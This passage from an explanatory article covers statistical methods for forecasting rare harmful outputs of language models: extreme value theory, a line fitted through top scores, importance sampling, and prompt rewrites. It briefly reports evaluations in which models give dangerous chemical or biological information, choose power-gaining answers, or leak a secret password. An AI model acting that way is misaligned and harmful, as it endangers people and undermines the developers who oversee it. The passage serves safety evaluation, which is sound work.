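Maia Polo and colleagues compared the estimates with the true quantiles from complete grids for three benchmarks. Every version of PromptEval was more accurate than plain averages. In most cases 200 replies, less than a hundredth of the complete grid, were enough to estimate the median accurately, but extreme quantiles usually needed more. On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated quantiles over 100 templates using no more replies than it takes to run two templates in full. Its advantage over plain averages shrank when the researchers kept only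 a fifth of the templates.

The logistic model assumes that a better template is better on every question. The clinic's three wordings violate this assumption because each was the worst on a different query. PromptEval estimates a template's average score across questions, where the model's resulting errors can partly cancel. Those errors would matter a great deal to anyone using the model to find the worst wording of each question.

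PromptEval's theorem proves only consistency. If the logistic model is correct, the estimated quantiles approach the true ones as the numbers of templates and questions grow without limit. Unlike a Clopper-Pearson bound, the theorem gives no guarantee for any finite number of replies, such as 200.

Later methods also rely on statistical models when data are scarce. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses mixtures of beta distributions for low-budget evaluations. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) starts from an assumed distribution for each prompt, called a prior, and uses the results so far to choose which prompt to sample next. On JailbreakBench, the method had tried only 26% of the prompts after generating as many replies as there were prompts, so its estimates for the other 74% came from the prior alone. It had tried every prompt by the time it had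 generated four times as many replies.

### Extreme value theory

For prompts outside a fixed list, forecasters turn to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in big samples. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, plays the part for maxima that the central limit theorem plays for averages. As *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) states it, the theorem concerns the largest of n independent draws, shifted and rescaled as n grows. If its distribution settles down to a limit, that limit must belong to one of three families. A single formula, the generalised extreme value distribution, covers all of them:

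H(x) = exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)).

The parameter ξ sets the shape of the tail. A positive ξ gives the Fréchet family, in which very large values are comparatively common and have no upper limit. A negative ξ gives the Weibull family, in which values have a finite maximum. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−e^(−x)), the Gumbel distribution, whose tail falls off roughly exponentially.

The theorem leaves ξ unknown, and forecasts are very sensitive to it. Let σ be the scale of the scores above the level that one query in 100 exceeds. The level that one query in 100,000 exceeds is 3.7σ higher if ξ is −0.2, 6.9σ higher if ξ is 0, and 14.9σ higher if ξ is 0.2.

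Estimating ξ takes a lot of data. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) uses a standard large-sample formula that puts the error of the estimate at about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of scores in the tail. With ten tail scores and ξ near 0, the error is roughly 0.3, which is too large to distinguish the three values above. Detecting a difference of 0.10 in ξ between two models takes about 1,570 tail scores from each, or about 31,400 prompts per model if the tail is the worst 5%.

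Zhou's pilot shows that a small sample can mislead. With 2,000 prompts per condition, adding noise to the inputs of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97, and the fit passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the two estimates were 0.907 and 0.916.

Even those larger estimates assumed the wrong kind of tail. The scores were toxicity probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, whereas a positive ξ implies that scores have no upper limit. Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, which have no limit, and used only the worst 1%. For the four models tested, this lowered ξ from between 0.91 and 1.21 to between −0.18 and 0. A forecaster therefore has to choose a scale for the scores before assuming anything about their tail.

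### A straight line through the ten highest scores

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with the elicitation probability p of a query, the chance that one random reply to it shows a particular behaviour. For the clinic, this is the chance that a summary leaves out the allergy. The value of p is informative even before anything has gone wrong. A query with p = 0.01 and one with p = 0.000001 would both probably pass a single test, but the first is a much worse sign.

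They convert p to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which is −2.6 for p = 0.000001 and 0.37 for p = 0.5, and rises without limit as p approaches 1. Any forecast of ψ therefore converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. The method has four steps:

1. Measure ψ for each of m evaluation queries.
2. Take the ten highest scores and estimate from each one's rank the share S of all queries that score higher.
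3. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries exceed a higher score.
4. Extend the line to the score Q that one query in n exceeds, and use it as the forecast for the worst of n queries.

At the score Q, the share S is 1/n, so ln(1/n) = aQ + b. Since ln(1/n) is −ln n, this gives

Q = −(ln n + b) ÷ a.

The paper's equation has ln n − b in place of ln n + b, which appears to be a sign error. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), which studies the same forecaster, uses the formula derived here.

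Suppose the clinic's line puts p at 0.1% for one query in 100 and at 1% for one in 1,000. Between those points −ln p falls by a third, and on a straight line it falls by another third with each further factor of ten:

| One query in | −ln p | Chance of omitting the allergy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.36 | 26% |

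The last three rows are forecasts. For this line, a is −5.68 and b is −15.58. With these values, the formula as printed would give 99% instead of 13% for one query in 100,000.

The same line can also be used to forecast the share of queries with a p above some threshold, and the chance of at least one bad reply when each of n queries gets a single reply. That chance can be high even if no query is risky on its own. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of a bad reply, the chance of at least one bad reply is 63%.

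### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues forecast whether Claude models from 2024 would give out dangerous information on 19 chemical and biological topics. Another model, trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, wrote 100,000 queries per topic. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of these and forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. As a baseline they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores ψ, which they call the log-normal method because it makes −ln p log-normal. These are the average errors in orders of magnitude, over all deployment sizes:

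| Evaluation queries | Straight line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 500 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

The overall averages were 1.7 for the line and 2.4 for the baseline, so a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 50 with the line and about 250 with the baseline. More data helped the line much more than the baseline, probably because the baseline's shape still depends mostly on ordinary queries when there are more of them.

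The line's forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the truth 72% of the time. Since its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 on average. The line underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, while the baseline did so in 72%. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release a model.

The forecasts were closer when Jones and colleagues measured p by sampling up to 500 replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking each for a keyword. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest p would exceed 0.5.

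They also tested forecasts on 100,000 system prompts written by a model, each assigning an assistant a field of work and a personality. They measured the chance that Claude would choose a misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions, such as one that gained it power. The line's average error was 0.05 in probability, against 0.12 for the baseline. A developer most needs a forecast when no system prompt in the evaluation has pushed that chance above 0.5. In those cases the errors were 0.14 for the line and 0.18 for the baseline, so the line's advantage was much smaller.

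In all these experiments the deployment was at most about a thousand times larger than the evaluation, because checking a larger one would have been too expensive. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries with only a little more extrapolation. That is true on a logarithmic scale, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, and they tested increases of only about a thousandfold at most.

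### Small probabilities and ordinary rewrites

Fitting the line requires an accurate p for each query, and small probabilities take many samples to estimate. In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues instead computed the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. This takes a single pass through the model but ignores every other way of conveying the same information.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the chance of any harmful reply by importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful replies more often, sample k replies from the altered model, and correct for the change:

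estimate of p = (1/k) × sum over harmful replies of (probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model).

If the altered model is 1,000 times more likely than the original to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as one thousandth of a reply. The estimate is right on average, however the model is altered. But if the altered model seldom produces a kind of harm that the original can produce, most samples will miss it and the estimate will usually be too low. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

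On 313 harmful requests, the estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Estimating probabilities of around 0.0001 took 500 samples. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, a forum post, reports an even more efficient method.

Many of these requests had a small chance of getting a harmful reply. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the shares were 0.3% and 17.9%.

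Angell and colleagues then had another model, Grok-3, write 25 rewrites of each of 309 requests, with no attempt to trick the model being tested. Many rewrites changed the chance of harm by several orders of magnitude. They checked the worst rewrites by drawing 100 ordinary samples for each of 100 requests:

| Model | Harmful reply within 100 samples, original | Harmful reply within 100 samples, worst rewrite |
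|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The comparison is between one original prompt and the worst of 25 rewrites, so part of the gap comes from having more attempts. Noise is a less likely explanation, because the chosen rewrites produced harmful replies again when resampled. Some rewrites may also have changed the request, since one printed example drops the second of two questions.

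These results make it risky to judge a model from one phrasing of each request, so Angell and colleagues tried to predict the worst risk over many. They split the 7,725 rewrites at random, using 30% for evaluation and 70% as an imitation of deployment. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries has a higher risk is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

They estimated F from the evaluation queries, and the resulting predictions closely followed the risks in the other set.

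The random split makes this test easier than it looks because it doesn't keep rewrites of the same request together. On average, 7.5 of a request's 25 rewrites land in the evaluation set and 17.5 in the deployment set. The chance that a request has no rewrite in the evaluation set is about one in 7,500. The experiment therefore supports predictions about new phrasings of requests that the evaluator has already tested. Testing predictions about new requests would have required keeping all 25 rewrites of each request in the same set.

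Although Angell and colleagues introduce these predictions with extreme value theory, the predictions use only the observed distribution and assume no shape for the tail. This works for risk levels that appear in the evaluation set but fails for higher ones. Suppose one of about 2,300 evaluation queries has a risk above τ. The formula then gives a 90% chance that at least one of 5,400 new queries will too. If no evaluation query has a risk above τ, the formula gives 0%, but even with independent queries the data would be compatible with a chance as high as 99.9%.

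Other researchers estimate the probability of rare failures directly under a stated prompt distribution. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with random prompts, keep those with the most extreme replies, generate variations whose replies are at least as extreme, and repeat. If each round keeps the most extreme tenth, and 40% of the prompts after three rounds produce replies that pass the target threshold, the estimated probability of such a reply is 0.1³ × 0.4, or 0.04%. They applied this method to excessively long and repetitive replies and needed as few as 200 evaluations.

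Their prompts are token strings generated from random numbers using a second model, and changing that second model changed the probabilities substantially. They therefore present the results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often users will see the behaviour. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests combining the two approaches by using direct methods to get accurate values of p for the line that Jones and colleagues fit.

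### Where the straight line breaks

Extreme value theory does not guarantee that the line is straight. Jones and colleagues argue that if the highest scores tend towards a Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of S is close to linear in the tail. But the maximum of normally distributed scores also tends towards a Gumbel distribution, and, as Schwarzer and Niekum point out, the logarithm of S for a normal distribution keeps curving. Over a fixed extrapolation, the curve matters less as the evaluation set grows, but it may still matter at the sizes people use. Jones and colleagues expect a Gumbel distribution in particular because of an analogy with how a model's average error falls during training, but that analogy is suggestive at best.

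Schwarzer and Niekum divide the error of a forecast into noise, curvature and missing kinds of input. Noise causes error even when the tail is straight. With ten points and a deployment 100 times larger than the evaluation, the fitted line tends to be too high, and the average forecast matches the worst score expected from 4.6 times as many queries. This may explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. Curvature makes the forecast too high if the tail thins out faster than the line, and too low if it thins out more slowly.

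Kinds of input that are missing from the sample always push the forecast down. Suppose one clinic query in 5,000 is a scanned letter that the software garbles, so the summary almost always omits the allergy. A sample of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of containing no scanned letters. The ten highest scores then all come from typed messages, and the line may fit them perfectly and forecast a worst risk of 13%. The next 100,000 queries will include about 20 scanned letters, each with a risk close to 100%. The scanned letter is the rare prompt from the proof that no sample bounds the true worst case, and a straight line fitted to the scores of other prompts doesn't reveal it.

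Schwarzer and Niekum found errors in this direction on real messages. They took user prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chats and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose for its large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for the worst of 2,050 other prompts.

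The proposed remedy is to train the model until the forecast fits it. In an artificial game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. A version that changed the model as little as possible cut the error by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts and improved the forecast on 33 of 40 held-out sets. The training needs a large scored set of the dangerous inputs, so it can't help with a kind of input that nobody has thought of.

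*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) fits a slope to the severity of models' factual errors but doesn't extrapolate from it, warning that the slope is "not a calibrated extrapolator". It instead counts severe errors among about 4,000 queries and scales up the counts, which gives roughly 3,000 per million queries for the best models and 53,000 to 63,000 for the worst. These errors are common enough to count directly, without a forecast based on the tail's shape.

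### What the score measures

An accurate forecast of a score can still miss harm that the score doesn't measure. Schwarzer and Niekum scored the password game by the probability that the reply's first token was the password. When they sampled longer replies from one model, it leaked the password in 388 of 8,064, and 170 of those leaks came only after the first token. Even a perfect forecast of the first-token score would have missed those 170 leaks. The fixed sentences that Jones and colleagues used also miss some harmful replies, and their keyword check can flag a reply that mentions the keyword but isn't useful.

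Judges' errors matter most when harm is rare. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, a query with a true risk of one in a million appears to have a risk of about one in 1,000. The ten highest scores may then belong to the queries whose replies the judge most often wrongly flags, and the line fitted to those scores would extrapolate the judge's mistakes. The wording of the judge's instructions also matters. Maia Polo and colleagues tried 100 versions, and 36 of them changed the ranking of four models.

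People can also disagree about what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of incidents in use by multiplying the failure rate on 90 prompts by the number of queries. Broader definitions, which included gibberish or any reply that wasn't a refusal, changed both the totals and how the models' failure rates compared.

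Finally, forecasts of the worst case are far more sensitive than averages to a change in the mix of queries. A new kind of query that makes up 0.01% of the clinic's traffic barely changes the average loss, but about ten of every 100,000 queries will be of that kind, and any of them may be the worst. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the password game's evaluation prompts only from the mildest kind of attack and the deployment prompts from the other kinds, the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Jones and colleagues didn't test such changes, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

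### What a failed forecast looks like

A single bad outcome doesn't prove that a forecast failed, because the worst of n queries depends partly on luck. Even if the clinic's line were exactly right, the highest risk among 100,000 queries would fall between 8% and 30% in nine deployments out of ten. The slope is uncertain too. An error of a third in the spread of the scores, which is typical with ten points, would move the central forecast from 13% to about 7% or 21%.

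According to the clinic's line, the chance of seeing a query with a 90% risk among 100,000 queries is about one in 20 million, so even one would be strong evidence that the tail had changed shape or that the evaluation had missed a kind of query. On a graph, the highest scores in use would sit far above the extended line, as they did for the toxic prompts.

The clinic can look for some of these failures before release by fitting the line to 100 of its 1,000 queries and checking it against the other 900. This would reveal strong curvature, and repeating it with different sets of 100 would show how much the forecast depends on which queries are chosen. It would not reveal failures on scanned letters if all 1,000 queries were typed. If the score is a poor proxy, the forecast may pass every check even though the summaries omit patients' allergies, and the clinic will find out only by having people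 read them.
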